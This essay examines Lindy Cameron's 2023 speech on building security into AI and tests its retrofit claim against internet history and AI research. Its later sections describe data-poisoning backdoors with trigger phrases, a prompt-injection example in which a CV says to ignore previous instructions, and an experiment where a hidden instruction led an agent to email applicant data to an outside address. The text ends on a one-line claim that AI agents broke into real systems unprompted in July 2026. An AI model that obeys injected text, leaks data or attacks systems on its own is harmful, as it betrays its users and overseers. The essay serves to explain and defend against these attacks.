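# Lindy Cameron's June 2023 Chatham House speech on building security into AI

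## What Cameron said, and what the press attributed to her

On 14 June 2023 Lindy Cameron, then chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), spoke about artificial intelligence at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. She argued that the internet's early enthusiasts gave little thought to security, that criminals and hostile states still take advantage of this, and that AI developers risked making the same mistake. Most reports quoted the passage in which she warned against relying on being able to "retro-fit" security in later years. Within five weeks, three versions of that warning were circulating, and they differed considerably in how much they claimed.

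The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and advises on cyber attacks and responds to them. Cameron came to it from government rather than engineering. According to the UK government's *Lindy Cameron Appointed as New Permanent Under-Secretary, Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, she worked in the private sector, then spent two decades in international development and national security, with postings in Baghdad, Kabul and Helmand, before joining the NCSC (2020 to 2024) and becoming High Commissioner to India in April 2024. She has been the top civil servant at the Foreign Office since 19 October 2026.

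The argument uses a few terms from computer security. The NCSC's *Advent Glossary* (2018) defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in software, a system or a process that an attacker may seek to exploit. A patch is a change to software already in use that removes a vulnerability. Patching is the usual form of retrofitting security, which means adding protections to a technology after its makers have designed it and people have begun to use it. Vendors are the companies that make or sell a technology.

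### The setting

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, two NCSC staff members, David C and Paul J, wrote in *ChatGPT and large language models* that it was one of the fastest growing consumer applications ever, and that competitors were rapidly deploying models they had until then developed internally.

On 30 May, two weeks before the speech, leading AI scientists and the heads of major AI companies signed a one-sentence statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. On 7 June, the British government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* announced that the country would host the first major global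 summit on AI safety that autumn, and referred to the experts' warning of the week before. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the European Parliament was due to vote on its proposed AI Act on 14 June, the day Cameron spoke.

The programme for Chatham House's *Cyber 2023* (2023) concerned cyber security and the global economy, but Cameron gave almost her whole speech to AI. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2023* (2023) later listed the speech among the events of the year as a major speech.

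### The speech

The NCSC published a transcript, *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House* (2023). After speaking briefly about Russian cyber operations and online fraud, Cameron said the rise of AI felt in many ways like the explosion of the internet in the 1990s, which she had watched as a young management consultant. She recalled that start-ups appeared everywhere, and that the accepted wisdom was that the internet would be a benign place where people behaved responsibly, so there was little concern for building security in. "How wrong we were," she said, adding that some of today's attackers exploit vulnerabilities as old as the internet itself. Her account is a personal recollection and names no protocol, product or incident, yet most of her later argument rests on it, because she offered no case of an AI system whose makers had tried to add security late and failed.

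Cameron concluded from the analogy that society cannot rely on retrofitting security into AI in the years to come, nor expect individual users to carry the risk alone. She said security therefore has to be a core requirement during development. She called this approach "secure by design" and attributed it to the whole Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Under it, vendors take more responsibility for the security of their products and supply chains from the outset. Her wording was moderate, in that she asked vendors to take "more" responsibility, not all of it, and objected to users bearing the risk "solely".

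Cameron then said that security "can often be a secondary consideration when the pace of development is high." She argued that much of today's digital architecture stands on flawed foundations, and that the AI industry's would be flawed too without action now. AI developers, in her view, must predict possible attacks and find ways to mitigate them, or they risk designing vulnerabilities into future systems.

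Cameron then briefly described Britain's strengths as an AI country, using the same figures as the summit announcement (£3.7 billion contributed to the economy, 50,000 people employed), and defined some terms for a general audience. She said artificial intelligence covers computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as visual perception or translation. Most modern AI comes from machine learning, in which a system learns its own rules by finding complex patterns in data. A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system trained on a large amount of text, typically from the internet. Training turns the relationships between words into a probability model, which the LLM uses to answer questions. Cameron added that even the creators of LLMs do not fully know what happens inside them, and called this lack of explainability one of the key safety and security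 challenges the NCSC was working on.

On top of the general demand that vendors build security in, Cameron named three priorities for the NCSC itself:

- **Helping organisations that use AI to understand the risks they run.** The NCSC had already issued security principles for machine learning and guidance on LLMs. Cameron gave two examples of new risks: an attacker who manipulates the data from which a model learns, so that certain inputs later produce unintended behaviour, and an employee who types confidential information into an LLM. Cameron also wanted chief executives to make security central to their decisions about investing in AI.
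- **Using AI for defence.** AI could make the detection of attacks, and the response to them, faster and more accurate. Here Cameron also made an economic case, citing the "sense of urgency and responsibility" of which the prime minister, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech to London Tech Week 2023*, had spoken two days earlier.
- **Understanding how adversaries use AI, and disrupting them.** Cameron said that China was positioning itself to lead the world in AI and would, if successful, use that lead to seek a dominant role in global affairs. LLMs lower the barrier to some attacks: a foreign criminal with weak English can now write a convincing spear-phishing email, a fraudulent message tailored to one target.

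These priorities cover attacks on AI, attacks using AI and defence using AI. The retrofit argument applies only to the first. Designing a model to better resist tampering does little to stop a criminal from using it, as any customer might, to polish an email.

Cameron closed by warning that, amid the "huge dystopian hype" about AI, there was a danger of missing the real, practical steps needed to secure it. She did not say whose hype she meant. The extinction statement, published two weeks earlier, is the obvious candidate, but the government she served had just cited it in announcing its summit, which she welcomed in the same speech. Her remark is best read as a complaint that the larger fears could draw attention away from work that organisations could already do. She did not argue that those fears were false.

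### Security as a condition of safety

Cameron used "safe" and "secure" side by side for most of the speech, but in one sentence she called security "an essential pre-requisite" for AI that is safe, ethical, explainable, reliable and as predictable as possible.

Safety and security differ in whether anybody is trying to cause the failure. A medical model that recommends a wrong dose because its training data were poor is unsafe, although no one has attacked it. If a model recommends correct doses until an outsider tampers with it, its makers may have done excellent work on safety, but the results last only as long as nobody interferes. Security comes first in the sense that safety depends on it, but it is not sufficient, because a perfectly secure model can still give bad advice. The claim that security comes first is less convincing for some other items on Cameron's list. A simple spam filter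 whose rules anyone can read is easy to explain and may also be easy to fool, so explainability does not seem to depend on security in the way that safety does.

The NCSC kept to this ordering in November 2023, when it published guidelines for secure AI development endorsed by agencies from 17 other countries. Its *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* described cyber security as an "essential pre-condition of AI system safety".

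### Reports of the speech

The first reports were mostly faithful. The law firm Pinsent Masons, the public-sector technology site UKAuthority (2023) and the UK Defence Journal (2023) all reproduced the sentence on retrofitting as it appears in the transcript. UKAuthority added its own comment that the issue had significant implications for AI in public services and defence. *Artificial Intelligence "must be developed with security at its core"* (Sims, 2023) put "baked into" and "inadequately secure" in quotation marks, but neither phrase is in the transcript. They may come from a press notice, and they do not distort Cameron's argument.

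GovConExec's *UK Cyber Chief Urges Developers to Secure AI Tech* (2023), which drew on the UK Defence Journal's report, departed more seriously from the speech. It attributed to Cameron the claim that a secure by design approach "would eliminate the need to retrofit security into AI". She made no such promise. Even careful vendors miss things and have to issue patches, which is why the November guidelines include secure operation and maintenance as one of their four areas. The NCSC's own summary that month was also looser than the speech. It said Cameron warned of the "perils of retrofitting", as if adding security late were itself the hazard, whereas she had warned about depending on it.

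### The BBC interview

Many of the remarks now associated with the speech come from a later BBC article, *AI must have better security, says top cyber official*. The news aggregator Cyber Tzar's entry (2023) dates the article to 18 July 2023, nearly five weeks after the conference. The BBC interviewed Cameron and several other people and mixed their comments with its own narration, so a hurried reader can easily credit Cameron with all of it.

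Cameron directly contributed a sentence on retrofitting and a comment on responsibility. She did not want consumers to have to worry about the security of AI, but did want producers to be thinking about it. This is consistent with the speech but slightly stronger, since in June she had asked only that users not carry the burden alone.

It was the BBC, in its own narration, that said companies competing for position in a growing market may rush their systems out for sale without thinking about misuse. Cameron's nearest statement in June was her remark about the pace of development, in which she blamed speed and did not mention commercial rivalry. The two diagnoses overlap but call for different remedies. Better habits among developers might be enough if haste is the only problem, but if competition rewards companies that skip security, careful companies will be at a disadvantage until the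 incentives change.

The most dramatic line in the article came from Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, who warned that as people come to depend on AI for food delivery, autonomous vehicles and utilities, "attacks on those systems could be devastating". Cameron did not discuss such systems in the speech. She did talk about critical national infrastructure in another interview that June, with the New Statesman, but she discussed how well different sectors understood their suppliers, not AI. Later summaries did not separate Hannigan's words from Cameron's. SoS-VO, an online network for security researchers, reused the BBC's headline and combined Cameron's views, the BBC's narration and Hannigan's "devastating" in one paragraph that names only Cameron.

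### Three versions of the retrofit claim

The New Statesman interview, Sarah Dawood's *Lindy Cameron*, is also the source of the strongest form of the argument. Dawood wrote it in the week of the conference, and its headline quotes Cameron as saying "You can't retrofit security into AI". Those words do not appear in the article's text. On AI, Dawood quotes only the speech, including the line that "we cannot rely" on retrofitting. Cameron's closest remark in the interview itself was that the NCSC would challenge industry to build security into technology "from the start", and there she was talking about hardware and software in general. She may have said the headline's sentence in a part of the conversation that Dawood did not use. More probably, an editor shortened the line from the speech and changed "cannot rely on" to "can't".

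| Source | Wording | What it asserts about adding security later |
|---|---|---|
| Cameron, speech, 14 June 2023 | "We cannot rely on our ability to retro-fit security into the technology" | It may work, but nobody should plan on it |
| Dawood, headline, same week | "You can't retrofit security into AI" | It does not work |
| BBC, interview, 18 July 2023 | "it will be much more difficult to retrofit security" | It can work, at a much higher cost |

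The headline is the strongest claim and the easiest to refute. Taken literally, it is false if even one developer adds one lasting protection to an AI system already in use. But people often say "you can't" to mean only "don't count on it", and in that sense the headline agrees with Cameron's speech.

Cameron told the BBC that retrofitting security will be much more difficult if developers do not apply "the right basic principles" in the early stages. Testing this claim would mean comparing the effort of securing a model early with the effort of securing a similar one late. She also gave the BBC a reason that is missing from the speech, the scale and complexity of the models. In June she had argued from history that adding security late went badly for the internet and would go badly again. The reason she gave the BBC concerns AI models themselves, so it could hold even if the internet is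 a poor comparison.

The sentence in the speech is about planning under uncertainty. It could still be true if many retrofits succeeded, as long as nobody could tell in advance which ones would. It is also separate from the claim about difficulty. Fitting a lift into an old building costs far more than including one in the plans, but engineers do it dependably, so an owner can rely on being able to have it done. A software filter placed in front of an AI model might be cheap to add but impossible to depend on. Evidence that late security is expensive therefore supports what Cameron told the BBC but doesn't settle her claim at Chatham House, which needs evidence that late security is unreliable.

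## Does the history of the internet support the argument?

Cameron's argument from history has four steps:

1. The people who built the internet expected its users to behave well, and left security out.
2. Attackers still exploit flaws from that time, and later repair has been costly and incomplete.
3. Developers are building AI in the same way.
4. Developers must therefore build security into AI now.

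The first two steps of the argument are claims about the past. The designers did leave security out of the internet's core, but mostly for reasons other than naivety. Later efforts to add security have had mixed results, with one large success and two efforts still unfinished after many years.

### What the designers left out, and why

The best evidence for the omission comes from David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who helped design the internet's protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data. In 1988 Clark published a paper on the thinking behind them, and Clark (2017), in *Designs for an Internet*, reprinted much of it with a commentary. The overriding goal was to connect existing networks. Seven further goals followed in order of importance. The internet had to keep working when networks or gateways (the machines that pass data between networks) failed, support several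 types of service, and accommodate many kinds of network. It also had to allow distributed management, be cost effective, make it easy to attach a computer, and account for the resources people used.

The list does not mention security, which Clark found odd in retrospect. Even the passage on surviving failures doesn't suggest that somebody might cause them on purpose. In 2008, Clark drew up a list of requirements for a new internet and put security first.

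The same paper gives reason to doubt that the designers expected a benign world. They put survival at the top of their goals because the network was for military use and might have to operate in a hostile environment. The enemy they had in mind would destroy equipment rather than join the network and lie. To survive losses in the middle of the network, they kept the record of each exchange in the computers at either end, and Clark acknowledged that this meant placing more trust in those computers. They also knew that lying was possible. A 1982 technical memo warned that a gateway could send false information about which networks it could reach, so that traffic might never arrive, and advised implementers to "bear this in mind". Clark judged that its author had identified a vulnerability but not a risk.

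Engineers had also considered encryption more than once. Paul Baran's earlier plan for a military network included it, according to the newsletter Keyed In, but the civilians who built the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, left it out because it added complexity and did little for their goals. Vint Cerf, who developed the core protocols with Bob Kahn, began work with the US National Security Agency (NSA) on a secure internet in 1975. In Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, Cerf said that the only equipment able to encrypt the traffic was classified. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key, but Cerf still saw it as a "speculative mathematical paper".

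The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* records that three researchers at GCHQ had already developed the method secretly in 1973, and that GCHQ disclosed this only in 1997. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, was therefore keeping secret one of the tools that the internet's designers lacked.

Cerf has given other reasons too. In the South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*, Cerf recalled that he had worked on the system for five years and wanted to see it run, and said that stopping to add public-key encryption would not have helped. Cloudmark's *“Father of the Internet” wasn’t thinking about attacks* reports that Cerf also assumed the Defense Department would use the protocols only over links it had already encrypted. David Reed, another early designer, wrote in a post quoted by Boing Boing (2002) that several of the designers came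 from security research and tried to make the architecture secure from the start, but that the NSA discouraged it. Reed's claim about the NSA was second-hand ("I am told").

These are recollections by people with reputations to protect, and they are not entirely consistent. In the Scientific American account, a practical public-key system arrived just after Cerf and colleagues had standardised the protocols in 1978. In the South China Morning Post account, it existed by 1977, and Cerf chose not to wait for it. In every version, though, the designers knew about encryption and went ahead without it.

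Admittedly, Cameron was describing the 1990s, when start-ups rushed online, not the design work of the 1970s. She may well remember the mood among businesses accurately, but the mood among engineers had already changed. Clark remembers security as an important but unresolved objective by the early 1990s. Companies then put shops and banks on a network whose designers had never planned for them. The designers "thought they were building a classroom, and it turned into a bank," according to a line from a Washington Post series quoted in CTVotersCount's *Net of Insecurity*.

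The reasons for the early internet's weak security matter because they call for different remedies. If the designers were naive, a warning like Cameron's would have been enough, but it would not have removed haste, official secrecy or a customer who did not ask for security. Cerf's impatience fits Cameron's remark that security comes second when development is fast, and it is a better parallel with AI than the designers' supposed naivety.

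David Crocker, who also worked on the early network, told the Washington Post that it is "silly" to think engineers could have solved these problems 30 or 40 years earlier, since nobody knows how to solve them even today. Cerf doubts that early security would have been wise even if it had been possible, because most early users were students who would have lost their keys and locked themselves out, and the network might never have caught on. Anyone who argues for building security in from the start has to consider this risk to adoption, which Cameron did not mention.

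### Three retrofits

Some of the internet's original security gaps are still open. Clark wrote in 2017 that false claims about routes were "not uncommon", and that operators often learned of them by telephone and took hours to isolate the network responsible. Later repairs have worked better for some gaps than for others.

At first, web pages were sent unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read them. HTTPS, which dates from the mid-1990s, encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. It also checks the site's identity, using a certificate from an organisation that the browser trusts. For many years sites used HTTPS mainly for payments and passwords, but by the 2020s the great majority of pages opened in the main browsers used it.

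Securing routing has gone less well. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which announce to their neighbours the addresses they can reach. Originally, any network could claim any address. Under the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the record. By the mid-2020s these records covered more than half of routes, but many networks still did not check them. A record also confirms only which network a route should end at, so an attacker can still invent a false path to that network.

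The domain name system, which translates names such as website addresses into numerical ones, originally had no way to prove that an answer was genuine. DNSSEC adds digital signatures that the computer looking up the name can check. Engineers published the first standard in the 1990s, but three decades later owners had signed only a few per cent of .com names.

HTTPS, secure routing and DNSSEC use similar cryptography but differ in how many parties have to act before anyone benefits. A website that adopts HTTPS protects its visitors the same day, whatever other websites do, and a few browser makers could push the remaining sites to adopt it by marking unencrypted pages as insecure. Routing has no such shortcut. Clark pointed out that as long as some networks do not sign their announcements, the others must either cut them off or accept unsigned claims, and if they accept them, they cannot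 tell a malicious network from one whose operator has not bothered to sign. Early adopters therefore take on the burden immediately but gain little until others follow. DNSSEC has the same problem, and a domain owner who makes a mistake with the signatures can take a working site offline.

Trust was the other obstacle to securing routes. Someone must vouch for the keys used in signatures, and Clark recounts that several countries, including Russia, refused to share a single ultimate authority with the United States. Whoever can confirm a network's claim to its addresses can also withdraw that confirmation. Dutch police once ordered RIPE, the registry that allocates addresses in Europe, to revoke a network's allocation, and RIPE could truthfully answer that it had no technical means to do so. A registry that issues certificates could not give that answer, because it can revoke them. Some operators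 therefore resisted securing routes for reasons that had little to do with cost.

Internet upgrades unrelated to security have also been adopted slowly. Cerf's original design provided too few addresses, and engineers began work on a larger system, IPv6, in the mid-1990s. When the South China Morning Post interviewed Cerf, Google estimated that only a little over a quarter of its users had it. Cerf thought that security had been easier to add than IPv6, and concluded that it "is retrofittable into the internet". HTTPS supports his view, as do the one-time codes that many sites now require along with a password. Both operate at the edges of the network, where a single company can install them. But neither fixes the layers underneath, and flaws there can still undermine the protections built on top. An organisation that issues HTTPS certificates usually checks who controls a domain by contacting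 it over the internet, so an attacker who diverts that traffic at the right moment can obtain a genuine certificate. To guard against this, issuers have added checks from several locations at once.

### Does a late fix cost more?

Software engineers have long believed that the cost of fixing a mistake rises steeply with delay, which makes the version of her warning that Cameron gave the BBC, that late security will be "much more difficult", more plausible. There is little evidence for this belief. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation of it to Barry Boehm's 1981 book and his related works. Boehm relied on data from large systems of the 1970s, in which the cost of a fix rose up to a hundredfold before the software reached the customer.

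Menzies and colleagues then tested the rule on 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. Developers had logged when each defect was introduced, when it was removed and how long the fix took. A typical design error took 11 minutes to resolve if caught in the design review, and 13 minutes if it survived until the test of the whole system. The time for requirements errors rose from 13 minutes to 24 over a similar span, but times varied so widely that the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was for planning errors, which took three times as long to resolve when they lasted until the first tests of the code as when they were caught early. They found no sign of a fortyfold or hundredfold rise.

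This is good evidence against a universal law, but weaker evidence about retrofitting because the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies also reported steep rises before delivery, so the absence of such a rise in the newer data still counts against those studies. But a product in use has customers who depend on its present behaviour, and other products built around it. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told an earlier workshop that defects in large projects cost well over a hundred times as much to fix after delivery as early on, though they supplied no data that anyone could check. The 171 projects were also mostly small, with a typical team of six working for about two months. All used the same management method, which relies heavily on early review, and their defects were mistakes of every kind, including errors in the documentation.

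Counting minutes of developer time would in any case leave out most of the work of retrofitting security to the internet. Writing the software that signs routes took far less work than persuading thousands of independent operators to use it.

### What AI changed in 2026

Richard Horne, who now heads the NCSC, launched its Annual Review on 3 November 2026 with a warning that Britain could soon face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne attributed the danger to AI's ability to find and exploit, on an enormous scale, vulnerabilities that people have "tolerated for far too long", rather than to new methods of attack. In the review itself, the NCSC blames years of "technical debt", the backlog that builds up when organisations take short cuts and postpone maintenance.

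This supports the claim that old flaws still do harm. But most of these flaws are mistakes in particular programs, many of them written long after the 1970s, and are not the kind Cameron meant by vulnerabilities as old as the internet. Routing and domain names, by contrast, lack a protection because nobody designed it in, and fixing bugs will not add it.

AI also speeds up the repair of mistakes in code, as Horne said in the same speech. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Horne added that major technology companies now fix hundreds in one update. According to Martin, a four-week trial of AI on British government networks grew into a live programme that has found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

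After a flaw is found, however, someone who knows the program still has to confirm it, write a patch and make sure that the patch breaks nothing else.

A patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. Martin quotes the Annual Review as saying that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a patch, because the victims had not applied it in time. Publishing a patch can raise the danger for those who delay, since attackers can study it to find the flaw. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to get ready for a surge of updates. Horne says AI has sped up both the discovery of flaws and the writing of patches. Installation still depends on budgets and on managers willing to interrupt a service, and some old machines no longer receive updates.

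So far the feared surge in attacks has not happened. Officials told Martin that they had seen no rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they control their own systems and can change them, but adds that this is "not a given".

### Which version of the claim the history supports

HTTPS is enough to refute a literal reading of the New Statesman's headline. The claim that security is hard to add later is better supported, but only for some repairs. Securing routes and domain names after the fact has been very hard, mainly because so many parties had to agree. For ordinary defects, the best data show that delay makes them little harder to fix, at least before release. AI is now making it easier to find and correct mistakes in code, which weakens the claim further.

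The history best supports the sentence Cameron spoke at Chatham House, that we cannot *rely* on adding security later. Three repairs to the internet used similar mathematics, but one achieved nearly complete protection, one partial and one very limited, and the most successful took more than twenty years. A planner in 1995 would have been foolish to count on any of them. Her warning is strongest where a repair needs many independent parties to act together, and weakest where one vendor can change a product for all its users at once. Many AI companies can do that because they run their models on their own servers, so if they had a fix, they could deliver it overnight.

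## Can security be added to an AI model later?

Developers can deliver a security fix overnight only to models that stay on their own servers, because nobody can update every copy of a model that the public has been allowed to download. For AI, it is harder to determine whether a fix exists than whether it can be delivered.

### Why nobody can patch a learned behaviour

A person wrote every instruction in an ordinary program. If a bank's website accepts a payment of minus £100, a programmer can find the line that should have checked the amount, correct it and test that everything else still works. The code around an AI model is also ordinary software, and attackers often get in through it. In *Securing the age of AI*, an interview in the magazine of BCS, a British professional body for computing, GCHQ says that most recent "AI supply chain attacks" were traditional software compromises.

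The model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little until the outputs fit the examples. It has no line containing a rule such as "obey the user" or "stop at this sign". A developer who discovers bad behaviour can train the model further on corrected examples, which usually makes the behaviour rarer but changes a great many parameters at once. The developer cannot tell from the parameters whether the behaviour has gone altogether or only for inputs that resemble the new examples, or what else has changed.

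Cameron said that even the creators of LLMs do not fully know what happens inside them. This is a better reason than her comparison with the 1990s to distrust security fixes made late, but it also weakens the case for building security in early, because a developer who cannot inspect a finished model for a flaw also cannot certify at the start that it will have none.

Cameron blamed "scale and complexity" in her BBC interview, and the evidence supports her more clearly on complexity than on scale.

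### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has designed to make a trained model give a wrong or unwanted result. In the best-known example, researchers put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier identified it as a speed-limit sign, though a human driver would still have stopped. The classifier made this mistake because it had learned to rely on visual patterns that people ignore, not because anyone had tampered with it.

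In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns. For instance, an attacker could add to the training set pictures of stop signs that have a yellow square on them and are labelled as speed-limit signs. The trained classifier would read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread those with a yellow square, a hidden response to a trigger known as a backdoor.

Prompt injection works through the meaning of words. An attacker places instructions in text that an LLM will read, and the LLM follows them instead of its user's or developer's. David C's December 2025 NCSC post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

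Cameron told Chatham House that machine learning brings an entirely new category of attack, "adversarial attacks", and gave the example of manipulated training data, which is known as poisoning. Researchers more often use the phrase for crafted inputs such as the stickers. She did not mention prompt injection, although the term dates from 2022. Her example favours her argument because poisoning happens before a model exists, so developers can take precautions early. Crafted inputs and prompt injection exploit what a model has learned from data that nobody has tampered with.

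### How little poison it takes

Earlier researchers who studied poisoning assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Developers train larger models on more text, so if the assumption were right, the largest models would be the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

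The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

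The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They trained a model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and whether the attack worked still depended on the number of poisoned examples when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

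Gibberish is a mild harm, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training survives the safety training that companies do before release, and earlier findings on this question conflict.

A backdoor is hard to find afterwards because the model passes normal tests unless someone uses the trigger. Removing one is more feasible. In a separate experiment, the team resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. This retrofit therefore works to some degree, but nobody can yet predict how well.

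The study partly supports Cameron on scale. Size does not protect a model, and a larger collection of text gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents. Backdoors may also be harder to remove from large models, but this is less certain. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived more often in larger models, but those researchers did not plant the backdoors during the main training.

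The defender has one advantage in moving second, because an attacker has to commit to particular documents and the developer can examine both the data and the model later. But only a developer who kept the training data and a record of where it came from can search the data for poison and retrain without the poisoned documents. Keeping that record is easy at the start of a project, but its absence may be impossible to make up for at the end. Of all the measures against these attacks, keeping this record best fits the case for early security.

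### A flaw without a known fix

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack on websites that use SQL, a language for querying databases. The attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a surname, and a badly built site passes them on as part of its own command. Programmers can fully prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats anything the visitor types as text.

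Developers can't make that separation inside an LLM. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the candidate's CV as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, therefore thinks there may never be a full remedy like the one for SQL injection. The post calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

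In a post, David C warns that AI could bring a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection. People first described that attack in the 1990s, websites adopted SQL anyway, and a decade of breaches followed before better habits made the attack rare. But websites did retrofit security successfully, because the remedy dealt with the cause and each site could apply it alone.

AI differs from the internet in a way that weakens Cameron's argument. The internet's designers left out a protection that they knew about, but the makers of LLMs have no complete remedy for prompt injection. Building security in from the first day would therefore not remove the flaw either, but only limit the damage.

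Much of the NCSC's technical advice now follows from this. According to David C, developers should rely mainly on ordinary, predictable software that restricts what the system can do, and less on keeping malicious text away from the LLM. The post recommends that when an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While an assistant reads an email from a stranger, for example, it should not have access to any tool that the stranger would not be allowed to use. Developers should also log what the system does, since failed attempts to use a tool may show that an attacker is still refining an attack. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, an LLM may be the wrong technology for it.

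Developers can also add filters that look for injected instructions, or train the model to ignore them. These defences lower the success rate of attacks, but a determined attacker who can keep trying usually gets past them. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks is not good enough, because an attacker's whole job is to find the other 1 per cent.

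### Security around the model

Willison wrote that post about CaMeL, a defence that leaves the LLM itself as vulnerable to prompt injection as before. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL protects AI agents, systems that act through software tools as well as answering in text. Willison explains it with an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

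1. A "privileged" LLM reads the user's request but never the email. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address from it, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and marks the contents as untrusted.
3. A second, "quarantined" LLM reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything.
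4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that the user has set. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

Suppose the email contains a hidden order to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The privileged LLM never receives the order, and the program has no step for forwarding mail, so the mailbox is not forwarded. The hidden text might still cause the quarantined LLM to return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's two-LLM design, proposed in April 2023, two months before Cameron's speech, had no defense against this attack. CaMeL catches the false address at the last step, unless the user approves it without looking.

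Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found CaMeL far more secure on that benchmark than several simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from its design. Text in an email can never add a step to the plan, so the assistant cannot carry out a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks". Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by eleven researchers who make the same trade-off by deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. CaMeL also needs someone to write the rules and keep them up to date. People who have to approve one action after another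 soon approve everything, so users again carry part of the burden that Cameron wanted to lift from them.

CaMeL was built for one agent, but many companies now link several. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants over Slack, a messaging service. They had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both ignored the instruction, but the agent in charge pasted the summary, hidden instruction included, into its orders to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole text as a request from its user and emailed the data to the outside address.

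In the researchers' wider tests, with five different LLMs, attacks on systems of several agents succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when every agent had it. The rate fell to zero when the researchers gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data. Complexity did make adding security later harder here, because each agent was secure by itself but joining them opened a gap that no test of a single agent would have revealed. Scale made it easier, because stronger LLMs tended to lose less usefulness when the extra protection was added.

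Security can be partly retrofitted to an AI model, contrary to the New Statesman's headline, *You can't retrofit security into AI*. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL treats the LLM as a black box, so a developer can put CaMeL around a model that another company has already trained. Building a product this way is closer to secure by design, because the developer has to decide early which tools the agent gets, where its data comes from and what the rules allow. An agent that already has free access to a company's mail and files would need rebuilding, and its users would lose features they had come to expect. Cameron's warning therefore holds up better for products built on AI than for the models inside them.

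### When the agent is the attacker

Cameron's speech described only human attackers. In July 2026, AI agents broke into or tried to break into real systems, though nobody had told them to.

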